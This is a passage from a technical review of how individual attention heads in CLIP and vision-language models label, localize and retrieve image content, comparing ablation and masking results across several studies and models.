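| ViT-B/16, LAION | 48 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 64 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 64 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The last row is the model whose heads Gandelsman and colleagues labelled. Of its 64 late heads, 43 lack a clean label by the strictest standard. By the looser standard, 28 lack one in the 2024 study and 10 in the 2025 study.

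Requiring three judges to agree should have lowered the counts, but they are higher for all six models, most likely because the labels became broader. Some of the heads with a perfect score in 2025 are labelled "Descriptive", "Visual" or "Subjects", which would fit almost any sentence about an image. The language models' judgements agreed well with one researcher's on 100 sentences, which shows that they applied the labels consistently but not that the labels are specific.

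The 2024 study concludes that larger CLIP models are easier to interpret. Heads in the two large models also shared labels with other heads less often (scores of 0.34 and 0.36, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for the small models). But the large models' advantage in fitting labels is clear only for the LAION models. Between OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, the share of heads that fit their labels rose by only one or two percentage points in the 2024 study and fell in the 2025 study.

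### Removing heads by their label

If a head writes location information, removing its contribution should change the model's behaviour when location matters and have little effect otherwise. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds placed on backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background and misclassify landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The researchers identified the location heads by hand, using the TextSpan sentences, and replaced their direct contributions with averages.

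In ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% on landbirds over water and from 66.2% to 77.8% on waterbirds over land. When bird and background matched, it changed by at most one point. This is the pattern to expect if the heads supplied information about the background, and it is much better evidence for that than a rise in average accuracy. The result was weaker in ViT-H, the largest model, where accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3% on the worst group and fell from 69.8% to 62.3% on waterbirds over water.

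Removing heads can help even if their labels are wrong. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads from ViT-L, the best of five attempts raised accuracy on the worst group to 57.7%, a gain 40% as large as the one from removing location heads. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed heads from a CLIP model one at a time and found that removing a single harmful head improved mean recall in a retrieval task by up to 1.2%. This method selects heads by their effect on the task, so it doesn't require knowing what they write.

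*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Waterbirds with what it calls interfering heads, which tend to attend to trees, grass and other background unrelated to the main object. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, removing these heads raised worst-group accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1% and average accuracy from 76.6% to 83.3%. Removing random heads gave a worst-group accuracy of 49.9% (mean of five trials, standard deviation 2.5 points) and left average accuracy at about 76%.

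These figures are close to those of Gandelsman and colleagues for the same architecture, where removing location heads raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 57.5% and overall accuracy to 83.8%. Their best random attempt reached 52.3%, about what one would expect from the best of five draws with the 2026 study's average and spread, so chance probably doesn't explain the gain. Whether the gain supports a particular description of the heads depends on how the experimenter selects them, because selecting heads by their effect on Waterbirds would produce some improvement whatever property the heads wrote.

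Madasu and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2025 by removing location heads and checking whether the model got worse at recognising locations. They used Country-211, a dataset in which the model must name the country where a photo was taken. Removing the location heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reduced accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Only one of this model's ten cleanly labelled heads is labelled "Locations", so a single head may account for most of the drop.

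The results were less specific for objects. On CIFAR-10, removing the object heads of a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with about half a point for location or colour heads. In ViT-L/14, removing even the object heads lowered accuracy by less than a point. The larger model may store the same information in several heads, so removing a few does little harm.

The 2025 study also removed all ten cleanly labelled heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy from 68.2% to 51.7%. Removing the four heads whose labels fitted worst reduced it only to 65.4%. This comparison is unfair because the groups differ in size, but Madasu and colleagues found that removing an equal number of random heads did much less damage than removing the cleanly labelled ones.

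Removing clean heads also affected social bias, measured by how unevenly CLIP associates occupations with faces of different groups. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the racial skew score fell from 64.6 to 55.6. The effect was much smaller in three other models, and in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 the skew rose slightly. Some of these heads evidently contribute to biased associations, but a consistent label is not a reliable sign that a head does.

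### Captions for heads in other encoders

TextSpan cannot directly label heads in a ViT trained only on images or class labels, because such a model's output does not share a space with text. *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* also captions heads in two such models, DeiT-B and Swin-B, using a procedure from Balasubramanian and colleagues. Swin-B restricts attention to local windows. Each caption is a sentence that summarises the visual patterns that a head responds to most strongly.

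Some of the captions for CLIP's ViT-B/16 are specific. One head responds to numbers, another to letters and another to heart shapes. But ten of the 48 captions are variations on "vivid or contrasting colours", so they do not distinguish those heads from one another. They may also partly reflect which images people find striking.

For DeiT and Swin, most captions are vaguer still. One DeiT head responds to "overall scene ambience", and the caption for one Swin head lists "urban views, human figures and small natural elements", which would fit many photographs. The captions show that any head can be given a text description, but not that heads in these encoders specialise as clearly as CLIP's best examples.

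Captions and TextSpan labels can also be checked against each other. The 2025 study by Madasu and colleagues lists cleanly labelled heads for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which may be the same model that the 2026 study captioned. In layer 11, both studies describe head 10 in terms of colour, and head 6's label, "Locations", fits its caption's "mountainous regions". But head 8 is labelled "Objects" while its caption describes intricate textures, and a "Locations" head in layer 10 has a caption about serene scenes. If the weights are the same, a perfect consistency score does not guarantee that another method will find the same property.

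### Head Pursuit in models that generate text

The heads of a VLM that generates text can be described using its output vocabulary, without a pool of sentences. The unembedding matrix has one row per token and turns the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. If a head writes a vector that points along the row for "red", it directly raises the score of "red".

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use these rows as the dictionary for an established algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit. The algorithm takes a head's outputs for many inputs and picks the row whose absolute dot products with these outputs have the largest sum. It then finds the combination of the rows chosen so far that best reconstructs the outputs, subtracts this reconstruction, and uses what remains to pick the next row in the same way.

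In the language model Mistral-7B, the method found one head whose top tokens were all months and another whose top tokens were all numbers. The logit lens, a simpler technique that lists the highest-scoring tokens for each input, gave "Sunday" and "breakfast" as the top tokens for the month head.

To rank heads by their relevance to a concept such as colour, Basile and colleagues restrict the dictionary to colour words. They calculate the fraction of the variance in each head's output that these words explain, usually with 50 rounds of the algorithm. In VLMs, they apply this to each language backbone head's output at the image tokens, averaged over patches.

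Their main experiment multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked heads by −1 or by 5 while LLaVA-NeXT-7B wrote captions for photographs. The model is built on Mistral-7B and has 1,024 heads, so eight heads are 0.8% of the total. The table gives the number of words for each concept in the captions as a percentage of the number without intervention.

| Concept | 8 heads × −1 | 16 heads × −1 | 16 random heads × −1 | 16 heads × 5 |
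|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 27% | 18% | 115% | 139% |
| Sentiments | 10% | 10% | 132% | 497% |
| Quantity | 84% | 10% | 103% | 150% |

Editing about 1% of the heads is therefore enough to suppress most colour and sentiment words, but quantity words require nearly 2%. The captions remained mostly accurate. With 16 heads reversed, a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 83% to 98% of its original value. In one example, "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". The method of ranking heads also matters, since reversing the eight heads that the logit lens ranked highest for colour did not reduce the number of colour words.

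In image classification, reversing 32 selected heads reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 12% of its original value, while reversing random heads from the same layers left it at 99%. Reversing the heads selected for digits also impaired recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. This suggests that the heads represent a concept that is not specific to one dataset.

The contrast with random heads was less clear in some other cases. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, reversing 32 random heads reduced accuracy on traffic signs to about 40% of its original value, so edits of that size damage these models more generally. The dictionary can also distort the ranking of heads. For sentiments in Gemma 3, Basile and colleagues had to exclude words that the model splits into several tokens, because otherwise the method selected heads that write individual letters.

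Multiplying a head's output by −1 is also a stronger intervention than removing it. If a head adds 2 to the score of "pink", removing it lowers the score by 2, but reversing it lowers the score by 4. The experiment shows that these heads can control whether the model mentions colour, but not how much the model normally relies on them. The method selects heads whose outputs point towards colour words, so reversing those outputs is expected to make colour words rarer. The stronger finding is that reversing so few heads has such a large effect and does so little damage to the rest of the caption.

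In text-to-image generators, the corresponding heads would usually be in cross-attention layers, where positions in the image being generated attend to the words of the prompt. Given the prompt "a red car", a colour head would write information from "red" into the part of the image where the car should appear. Rescaling the head should change the car's colour but not its shape or position. Basile and colleagues suggest amplifying or suppressing selected heads to steer image generation, but they tested their method only on models that produce text.

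### A topic or an operation?

Saying that a head "writes about colour" specifies only the subject of its output, whereas "attend to the previous token" specifies what a head does with any input. From the colour description alone, we can't predict which patches the head attends to, or whether it will write "red" or "blue" for a given image. The best-supported CLIP heads pass the output test and, for location, a reasonable intervention test. But no short rule for their attention has been tested on new images, so their operation is not yet known to be simple.

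The operation could be simple, at least for colour. If earlier layers have already stored colour in the patch tokens, a colour head could just copy the colour component to the CLS token. One could test this by changing a patch token's colour component from red to blue and checking whether the head's output changes in the same way.

TextSpan labels can miss part of what such a head does. They describe only what the head writes directly into the final image vector, but heads in every layer except the last can also affect that vector through later layers. A head in layer 21 that writes location to the CLS token may also write something quite different to the patches, which heads in layers 22 and 23 then use. Removing only the head's direct contribution leaves this indirect route intact. The pruning experiments of Madasu and colleagues and the reversals in *Head Pursuit* affect both routes, but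 they don't separate the damage caused through each.

Counting is harder to explain as copying. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that divides its attention equally between two identical dog patches writes the same vector as a head that attends to one. The head could get some information about the number if it also attends to a sink, because two matching patches would draw more attention away from the sink than one. Or earlier layers may have computed the number, and the "counting" head may only copy it. TextSpan would give the head the same label in either case.

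## Heads whose attention from text falls on the object described

If a prompt to a VLM contains "the mug on the left", a grounding head in the language backbone attends from the text to the image patches that show that mug.

### A query that carries a description

Suppose a prompt to LLaVA ends with "the mug on the left." Heads in earlier layers move information from these words into the vector of the final full stop. A grounding head then turns that vector into a query that gives high attention scores to image tokens whose keys indicate a mug on the left.

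The head attends from a text token to the image tokens that show what the text describes. It can do this only if earlier components have already stored the meaning of the whole phrase in that one text token, and stored what each patch shows in its image token in a form that the head can match.

The most similar heads in language models are retrieval heads, which researchers identify by checking whether the token the head attends to exactly matches the token the model writes. No image token is identical to the word "mug", so for images researchers need a box or an outline of the correct object.

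Averaging attention over all heads hides this operation. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads. Suppose three of them each put half their attention on a mug that covers 20 patches, or 0.025 per patch. In the average, those three heads contribute 3 × 0.025 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00007 to each patch of the mug. If the other 1,021 heads each put 1% of their attention on one sink token, that token gets about 0.01, well over 100 times as much. The average map then shows a bright spot in the background, and the mug isn't visible.

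### Selecting heads by the shape of their attention maps

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, searched ten VLMs for grounding heads. They assumed that a useful head puts much of its attention on the image and that this attention forms a compact cluster, since the patches of an object lie next to each other. This let them select heads without using the correct region. They call the selected heads localization heads.

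They used RefCOCO, a collection of 19,994 everyday photographs with 142,210 short expressions, each of which refers to an object with a known outline. They took 1,000 random pairs of image and expression from its training set and measured attention from the last text token, because under causal attention this token can gather information from the whole sentence. After excluding the backbone's first two layers, they proceeded as follows:

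1. For each head, add up the attention that the last text token gives to all image tokens, and average this attention sum over the pairs. Keep the heads that reach a threshold, which is 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.
2. For each pair, lay the head's attention out as a map and mark every patch whose weight is above the map's mean.
3. Group the marked patches into connected regions, counting patches that touch at a corner as connected, and compute the spatial entropy of the regions.
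4. Record which ten heads have the lowest entropy for that pair. A head's selection frequency is the share of pairs for which it is among the ten.

The threshold comes from sorting the heads by attention sum and finding where the curve bends most sharply. Most heads fall well below it.

If p is a region's share of all marked patches, the spatial entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

Suppose a head marks 20 patches. If they form a single region, the entropy is 0. If they form one region of 18 and another of 2, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33. If they form five regions of 4, the entropy is 1.61. Kang and colleagues state that the measure ranges from 0 to 1, but their printed formula can exceed 1. For example, three equal regions give 1.10. This does not affect the selection, which uses only the heads' ranking by entropy.

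In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 was selected most often, followed by head 13 of the same layer. The top three heads stayed the same when Kang and colleagues varied the threshold, and when they recorded from one to 14 heads per pair instead of ten.

To check whether these heads attend to the right object, each head's marked patches were compared with the object's correct outline using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area. Among heads with a selection frequency of at least 1%, those selected more often tended to have a higher average IoU, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. The check is meaningful because the correct outlines were not used to select the heads.

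### Low entropy rewards compactness

A compact attention map can still miss the object. Spatial entropy doesn't depend on where a region lies or how large it is, so a single region of 300 sky patches scores 0, as does one that exactly covers the mug. An attention sink can also produce a score of 0. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on one background token and spreads 0.2 evenly over the other 575 image tokens, only the sink is above the mean, so the entropy is 0. The attention sum of 0.5 also easily passes the threshold.

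Kang and colleagues tested how much each part of their method contributes by turning the selected heads' maps into boxes. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on RefCOCO's validation set using the same three heads for every image and using the three that score best on each image.

| Criterion | Same heads for every image | New heads for each image |
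|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| Both | 87.2% | 67.4% |

Neither criterion works well alone. Even with both, choosing the most compact maps for each image lowers performance by 20 points, because some heads form a compact cluster in the wrong place. Selection frequency filters out heads that are compact only by accident. But a head that attends to the same background token in every photograph would also have a high selection frequency, so the criterion does not ensure that the remaining heads follow the text, as Kang and colleagues argue it does. The evidence that the top heads follow the text is their overlap with the correct outlines.

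### From attention maps to boxes

The procedure that draws the boxes takes the maps of the three most frequently selected heads. It smooths each map, adds the three together and marks every patch above the mean of the sum. It then draws a convex outline around each group of marked patches, keeps the largest outline and encloses it in the smallest rectangle that fits.

The next table gives box accuracy on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two related collections, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. The expressions in RefCOCOg are longer, averaging 8.4 words compared with 3.6. Shikra-7B and CogVLM-17B are VLMs fine-tuned for locating objects, and GroundVLP is the best earlier training-free method that Kang and colleagues list.

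| Method | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | 86.5% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| Shikra-7B | 87.0% | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| CogVLM-17B | 92.8% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| GroundVLP | 65.0% | 68.8% | 74.7% |

Three heads of a general-purpose model come within 1.5 points of Shikra-7B on all three collections. Their lead over GroundVLP is largest on RefCOCO, at 21.5 points, and falls to 7.6 points on RefCOCOg. The weakest of the ten VLMs, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, reached 73.2% on RefCOCO. The heads were selected using training images and tested on different ones, so localization heads pass the attention test fairly well for expressions of this kind.

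"Training-free" means only that nobody trained the model further for this purpose. Kang and colleagues suspect that most of their VLMs had already learned about location, possibly from box coordinates in their training data. The results therefore don't show that learning to describe images is enough to produce grounding heads.

The procedure also contributes to the scores. Keeping only the largest outline assumes that the target is one connected object, which is usually right for RefCOCO. Smoothing raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 85.5% to 87.2%. When the task is to outline the object, SAM, a separate segmentation model, draws the outline from the box. On that task LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.2 with three heads, about the same as LISA-7B, a VLM fine-tuned for segmentation (74.1). It scored 70.3 with one head and 65.4 with five, so one head supplies most of the useful information and the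 fifth lowers the score.

### Other definitions select other heads

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, had earlier looked for "visual heads" in nine models of the LLaVA type. They used 5,700 questions from PointQA, a dataset in which every answer is a number from 1 to 7, and measured attention from the answer token to the image. They first ranked heads by total image attention. This gave different patterns on different benchmarks, so they added a concentration score,

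C = 1 − H / log N

where N is the number of tokens and H is the ordinary entropy of the attention weights. The score is close to 1 if a head puts nearly all its attention on one token and close to 0 if it attends to all tokens equally.

Unlike spatial entropy, this score does not depend on how the patches are arranged. A head that splits its attention between two neighbouring patches has the same concentration as one that splits it between opposite corners, but their spatial entropies are 0 and 0.69. Bi and colleagues' final score also weights concentration more heavily in early layers, while Kang and colleagues exclude the first two layers. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same head.

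Bi and colleagues found that attention to the image was high in the first layers, fell, rose again in intermediate layers and then declined. Drawing a box around the relevant object in the image hardly changed which heads attended to the image, but naming the object in the question activated additional heads. We would expect this from heads that match text to image content. However, most of the analysis concerns attention to the whole image, so the visual heads it identifies do not necessarily attend to the object described.

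Head scores correlated above 0.8 between models from the same family and below 0.1 between models from different families. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, report a similar pattern in newer models. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B have the same language backbone but different vision encoders and training data, and they share 86 of their top 100 heads. Apparently, the backbone's earlier training on text strongly influences which heads later take on this role.

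Park and colleagues select heads by correctness instead of compactness. They show a model several photographs, name an object that appears in only one, and check which photograph gets most of a head's attention from the object's name. The best head in each of four models was right 87% to 92% of the time, where chance was 18%. On a separate benchmark with ten images per question, a single head found the right image 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP and 65% for SigLIP. The comparison slightly favours the VLM, whose head can use the context and compare individual patches. This is good evidence that some heads match text with image content in new situations, although choosing a photograph is easier than finding an object within one.

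Two studies of Qwen3-VL-8B show how much the choice of definition matters. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) scored heads by whether their attention moves to the comic strip panel asked about in the prompt. They also applied Kang and colleagues' selection method and a third method, which picks heads with unusually high image attention. The top ten heads from each method had almost no overlap, and only 13 heads were in the top hundred for all three.

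Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, scored heads by their attention to the correct region and varied one choice at a time. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Changing the image collection left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the token from which they measured attention left 49. Choosing the last text token therefore has a large effect on which heads count as localization heads.

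### Small, multiple and absent objects

Small objects are hard to localize with any method based on patches. LLaVA-1.5-7B divides an image into 576 tokens, so an object that fills 0.1% of the image covers about 0.58 of a token. Even if the object lies within one patch, a box around that patch has an IoU of only 0.58. If the object straddles two patches and the box includes both, the IoU falls to 0.29, which counts as a miss. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) identifies too few visual tokens per object as one of two main reasons VLMs overlook small objects.

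Newer VLMs can write box coordinates themselves, but they also struggle with small objects. *Self-Improving Small Object Grounding in LVLMs* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on objects that fill 0.1% to 1% of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew a correct box for 61.4% of these objects in COCO, and InternVL-3.5-8B for 49.1%. In certain layers, attention was more concentrated when the model wrote the coordinates of an accurate box than of a poor one.

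Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers and picked the box with the lowest attention entropy in selected heads. Accuracy rose to 63.4% and 53.1%, but on Objects365, a second image collection, Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 43.0%. Low entropy was only a modest guide to accuracy, even though they had used correct boxes to choose the heads and so already knew that the two went together there.

Some heads attend to small details. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions whose evidence covered an average of 0.83% of the image tokens. Of the model's 576 heads, 17 put more than 5% of their image attention on those tokens, at least six times the share an even spread would give.

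Localization heads can also fail to separate similar objects. In an example from Kang and colleagues, the expression refers to the third banana from the right, but a localization head in LLaVA-1.5-13B attends to both the third and the fourth. The head matched "banana" but didn't resolve the position. If an expression refers to several separate objects, the box procedure keeps only the largest outline.

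As a partial solution, Kang and colleagues made a separate map for each noun in a caption, using the noun's attention instead of the last token's. With DeepSeek-VL-7B, this method scored 66.7 on a benchmark with many objects per image, compared with 65.7 for F-LMM, which trains an extra network to interpret the attention maps. They acknowledge that they have no complete method for such cases. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also traces localization to very few heads, avoids the problem by using only images with one object of the queried category.

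The box procedure returns a box even when the object is absent, because some patches are always above the map's mean unless the map is perfectly uniform. For example, it returns a box for "the giraffe" in a photograph of a kitchen. RefCOCO doesn't reveal this weakness because its expressions always refer to something in the picture. *Robust Reasoning Segmentation for Open-World MLLMs without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) notes that attention maps often highlight context unrelated to the target, and adds a small trained network that classifies whether the highlighted region is a target.

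How much a head attends to the image might indicate that an object is absent, even if where it attends does not. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) ranked heads by how much their image attention drops when the model names an object that isn't there. Adjusting 32 of these heads reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 37% to 23%, but it also reduced the share of present objects that the captions mentioned from 78% to 70%. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found that higher image attention is linked to more hallucination on some datasets and less on others, and that heads within the same model can differ in the same way. A simple threshold on image attention is therefore unlikely to detect absent objects reliably.

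Longer and less direct descriptions give mixed results. On ReasonSeg, where a query might ask for the item someone would use to hold liquid, three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 48.7, about the same as LISA-7B (48.8). *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) applied localization heads to video with newer models. The heads worked well on one dataset, where they slightly outperformed the paper's own method with InternVL3-8B, but did much worse on another dataset, which has more complex expressions.

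### Readable attention and the model's answer

All of these grounding results come from an outside procedure that reads the attention maps, and the model may not use the same information. When Kang and colleagues prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the coordinates of the described object, only 2.92% of its boxes on RefCOCOg were correct, compared with 82.3% for boxes drawn from its three heads. The format of the prompt or answer may explain some of this gap, but the result shows that a location can be easy to read from a model's attention even when the coordinates it writes are wrong.

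Attention to the relevant part of the image accompanies correct answers. In *Look at Where You Think*, five localization heads of Qwen2.5-VL-3B put 22.1% of their image attention on the evidence when the answer was right and 11.0% when it was wrong. But an easily visible object could cause both the higher attention and the correct answer. In the same study, increasing four localization heads' attention to image tokens left accuracy on 1,396 questions within 0.3 points of 74.1%. This result is only weak evidence that the heads are unimportant, because the change increased attention to the image in general, not to the relevant object.

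LLaVA also did poorly when Gandikota and Bau forced selected heads to attend to one comic panel and checked whether the answer described it. This succeeded 83.1% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where chance was 16.7%. Yet LLaVA-1.5-13B has some of the best localization heads that Kang and colleagues found. Gandikota and Bau suggest that controlling the answer this way requires training the vision encoder together with the language model, which was not done for LLaVA-1.5. The two studies selected different heads, so their results don't contradict each other, but accurate attention maps evidently do not guarantee control over the answer.

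An attention map also does not show what the head writes. Park and colleagues trained a small network for each head to identify the correct photograph from the head's output alone. Of the 100 heads that did best on this test, only 35 to 47 were also among the 100 that attended most reliably to the correct photograph. Many heads that attend to the correct photograph therefore write less recoverable information about it than other heads do. Even when a trained network can extract the information from a head's output, later layers may ignore it.

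Interventions can test whether the model needs these heads, and early results give reason to doubt both of the choices that define localization heads. Kadir and Sonntag found that Qwen3-VL-8B did not need the heads they had selected using the last token's attention. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) reports that blocking the visual input of heads ranked by entropy barely changed the answers of two smaller models but had a clearer effect in Qwen3-VL-8B.

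## What a model loses when its grounding heads are switched off

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park and colleagues looked for grounding heads that a VLM needs. They scored every head in the language backbone by how much it attends to the correct region, masked the highest-scoring heads, and measured how often the model could still locate an object. They call the heads they found visual retrieval heads.

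The model receives an image and an expression such as "the mug on the left", and writes the coordinates of the mug's box as text. A box again counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The true box also determines which image tokens a head should attend to.

### A common formula for scoring heads

Most earlier methods for finding retrieval heads, in text or in images, fit one formula. On a single example, a head's score is

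(1/|Q|) Σ_{t∈Q} Φ_{j∈K} [α(t, j)]

where α(t, j) is the head's attention from token t to token j. Q is the set of tokens from which one measures attention. K is the set of tokens that hold the evidence, here the image tokens whose patches overlap the true box. Φ reduces the attention on K to one number, and a last step combines the head's scores over many examples. The formula leaves three choices open:

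1. Q can contain the tokens of the prompt, which specify what to look for, or the tokens of the answer as the model writes it.
2. Φ can add up the attention on all tokens in K, or return 1 if the head's most-attended token lies in K and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The last step can average a head's scores, or count how often the head is among the top scorers.

Suppose a model writes four coordinates, and a head puts 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of its attention on the mug at those steps. With the sum, the head scores 0.25. If its most-attended token lies on the mug for only the first three coordinates, the other version of Φ gives 0.75. The sum measures how much attention falls on the object, while the other version gives the maximum score to a head that attends to the mug only slightly more than to anything else.

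Text retrieval heads are selected using answer tokens, the most-attended token and an average. Localization heads only partly fit this formula, because their selection depends on how compact the attention map is and doesn't use the correct region. Park and colleagues chose answer tokens, the sum and an average after comparing this method with versions that each changed one choice.

### Answer tokens or prompt tokens

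One paper concludes that the query tokens matter most. Masking 20 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B left 20.4% of boxes correct when the heads were chosen by answer-token scores, and 51.1% when they were chosen by prompt-token scores. The gap was 13.6 points in InternVL3.5-8B and 7.1 in InternVL3-8B, but only 0.2 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The likely reason is that the model computes each coordinate from the vector of the token it has just written, so the object's location has to reach that token. A head that attends from that token to the mug in the image can deliver the location directly, whereas the output of a head that attends from the word "mug" goes to an earlier token and affects the box only if another head later moves it to the latest one. The test also favours answer tokens, since it measures how well the model writes boxes and scores the heads as the model writes one.

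Prompt-token scores seem to find the necessary heads but rank them lower. When 50 heads were masked, choosing them by prompt-token score did more damage than choosing them by answer-token score in both Qwen3-VL-8B (7.2% correct, compared with 9.3%) and InternVL3.5-8B (10.4%, compared with 17.0%). The choice of Φ also matters more than the paper's summary suggests. In InternVL3.5-8B, 64.0% of boxes were still correct when Φ used the most-attended token, compared with 32.0% when it used the sum, a larger difference than the choice of query tokens made.

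In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid a piece of evidence, either a sentence or a picture, in a long mixture of text and images. They scored each head by its attention from the question to the evidence, minus its score when the question was replaced with "N/A". A head that attends to the same place whatever the question is therefore scores about zero. Masking the top 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B reduced accuracy in finding pictures from 55% to 0%. Masking the heads throughout did much more damage than masking them only during the answer, so part of their effect occurs while the model reads the prompt.

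Answer-token scores are easy to obtain. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell to 7.2% after masking heads selected with scores from one random answer token, and to 7.5% after masking heads selected with scores from all answer tokens. Five to ten annotated images gave nearly the same top 20 heads as 200 images.

### Grounding in eleven models

Park and colleagues mask a head by setting its output to zero before the model adds it to the residual stream. The table shows the share of correct boxes on RefCOCO. The researchers chose the heads using 200 images and tested the models on different images.

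| Model | Language backbone | No masking | 20 random heads | 20 visual retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5 | 86.1% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.0% |
| Magma-8B | Llama 3 | 68.8% | 64.0% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Llama 3 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 5.0% |
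| PaliGemma2-10B | Gemma 2 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | DeepSeekMoE | 93.0% | 91.6% | 21.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternLM2.5 | 90.0% | 86.8% | 11.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | GLM | 86.4% | 85.8% | 10.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | Phi | 74.2% | 73.8% | 18.0% |

Switching off the visual retrieval heads lowers accuracy by 56 to 85 points, while switching off random heads lowers it by at most 8 points. In the first four models, 20 heads make up 1.7% to 2.6% of the total.

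The decline is abrupt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still drew 79.3% of boxes correctly without its top five heads, but only 9.7% without its top ten. Either one of the next five heads is critical, or those heads had been compensating for the loss of the top five. On Toloka, a benchmark with more varied expressions, masking five heads lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 7.0%, even though four of the five were the same as on RefCOCO. A head's rank by attention is evidently a rough guide to how much the model depends on it.

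Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote boxes in the correct format almost every time, but it usually put them in the wrong place. The few correct boxes may be partly due to luck, since a large box near the middle of a photograph will often overlap the target. The correct format is weak evidence against wider damage, because a damaged model could probably still reproduce such a short, fixed pattern.

### Questions that don't ask for a box

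Park and colleagues masked the heads they had found on RefCOCO and tested the model on seven other benchmarks. If these heads only helped a model write coordinates, masking them should not affect its answers to ordinary questions. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAW (attributes) | 23.3 | 23.8 | 25.5 | 18.2 |
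| Spatial457 (single objects) | 32.2 | 41.3 | 35.8 | 27.0 |
| SpatialRGPT (object size) | 14.3 | 27.9 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| CV-Bench (spatial reasoning) | 21.8 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| MMStar (general vision) | 10.4 | 15.3 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 22.4 | 13.9 | 21.2 | 12.8 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 9.8 | 23.5 | 14.3 | 12.6 |

Masking 20 random heads changed these scores by between −4.6 and +3.4 points. On Spatial457, the benchmark with the largest falls, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 1.0 point. Despite its name, the part of Spatial457 used here contains questions about single objects rather than relations between them, and Park and colleagues class it with the attribute tests.

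Questions about the attributes of a particular object depend heavily on finding that object, as expected. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 9.8 points on MathVista, perhaps because MathVista problems also require calculation and can contain useful information in their text. But Qwen3-VL-8B lost 23.5 points on MathVista, more than it lost on counting, so the ranking of tasks by points lost depends on the model.

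A model that had correctly described a bicycle as purple answered, when asked about its colour after masking, that the bicycle was not clearly visible. This could mean that the model failed to find the object, or that the heads supply visual information of every kind. All seven benchmarks involve images, so they cannot distinguish a specific loss of reference from a broader loss of visual information. Li and colleagues found a similarly broad effect with the heads they studied. Masking those heads in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 points when it reasoned step by step.

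### Do the heads come from the text-only model?

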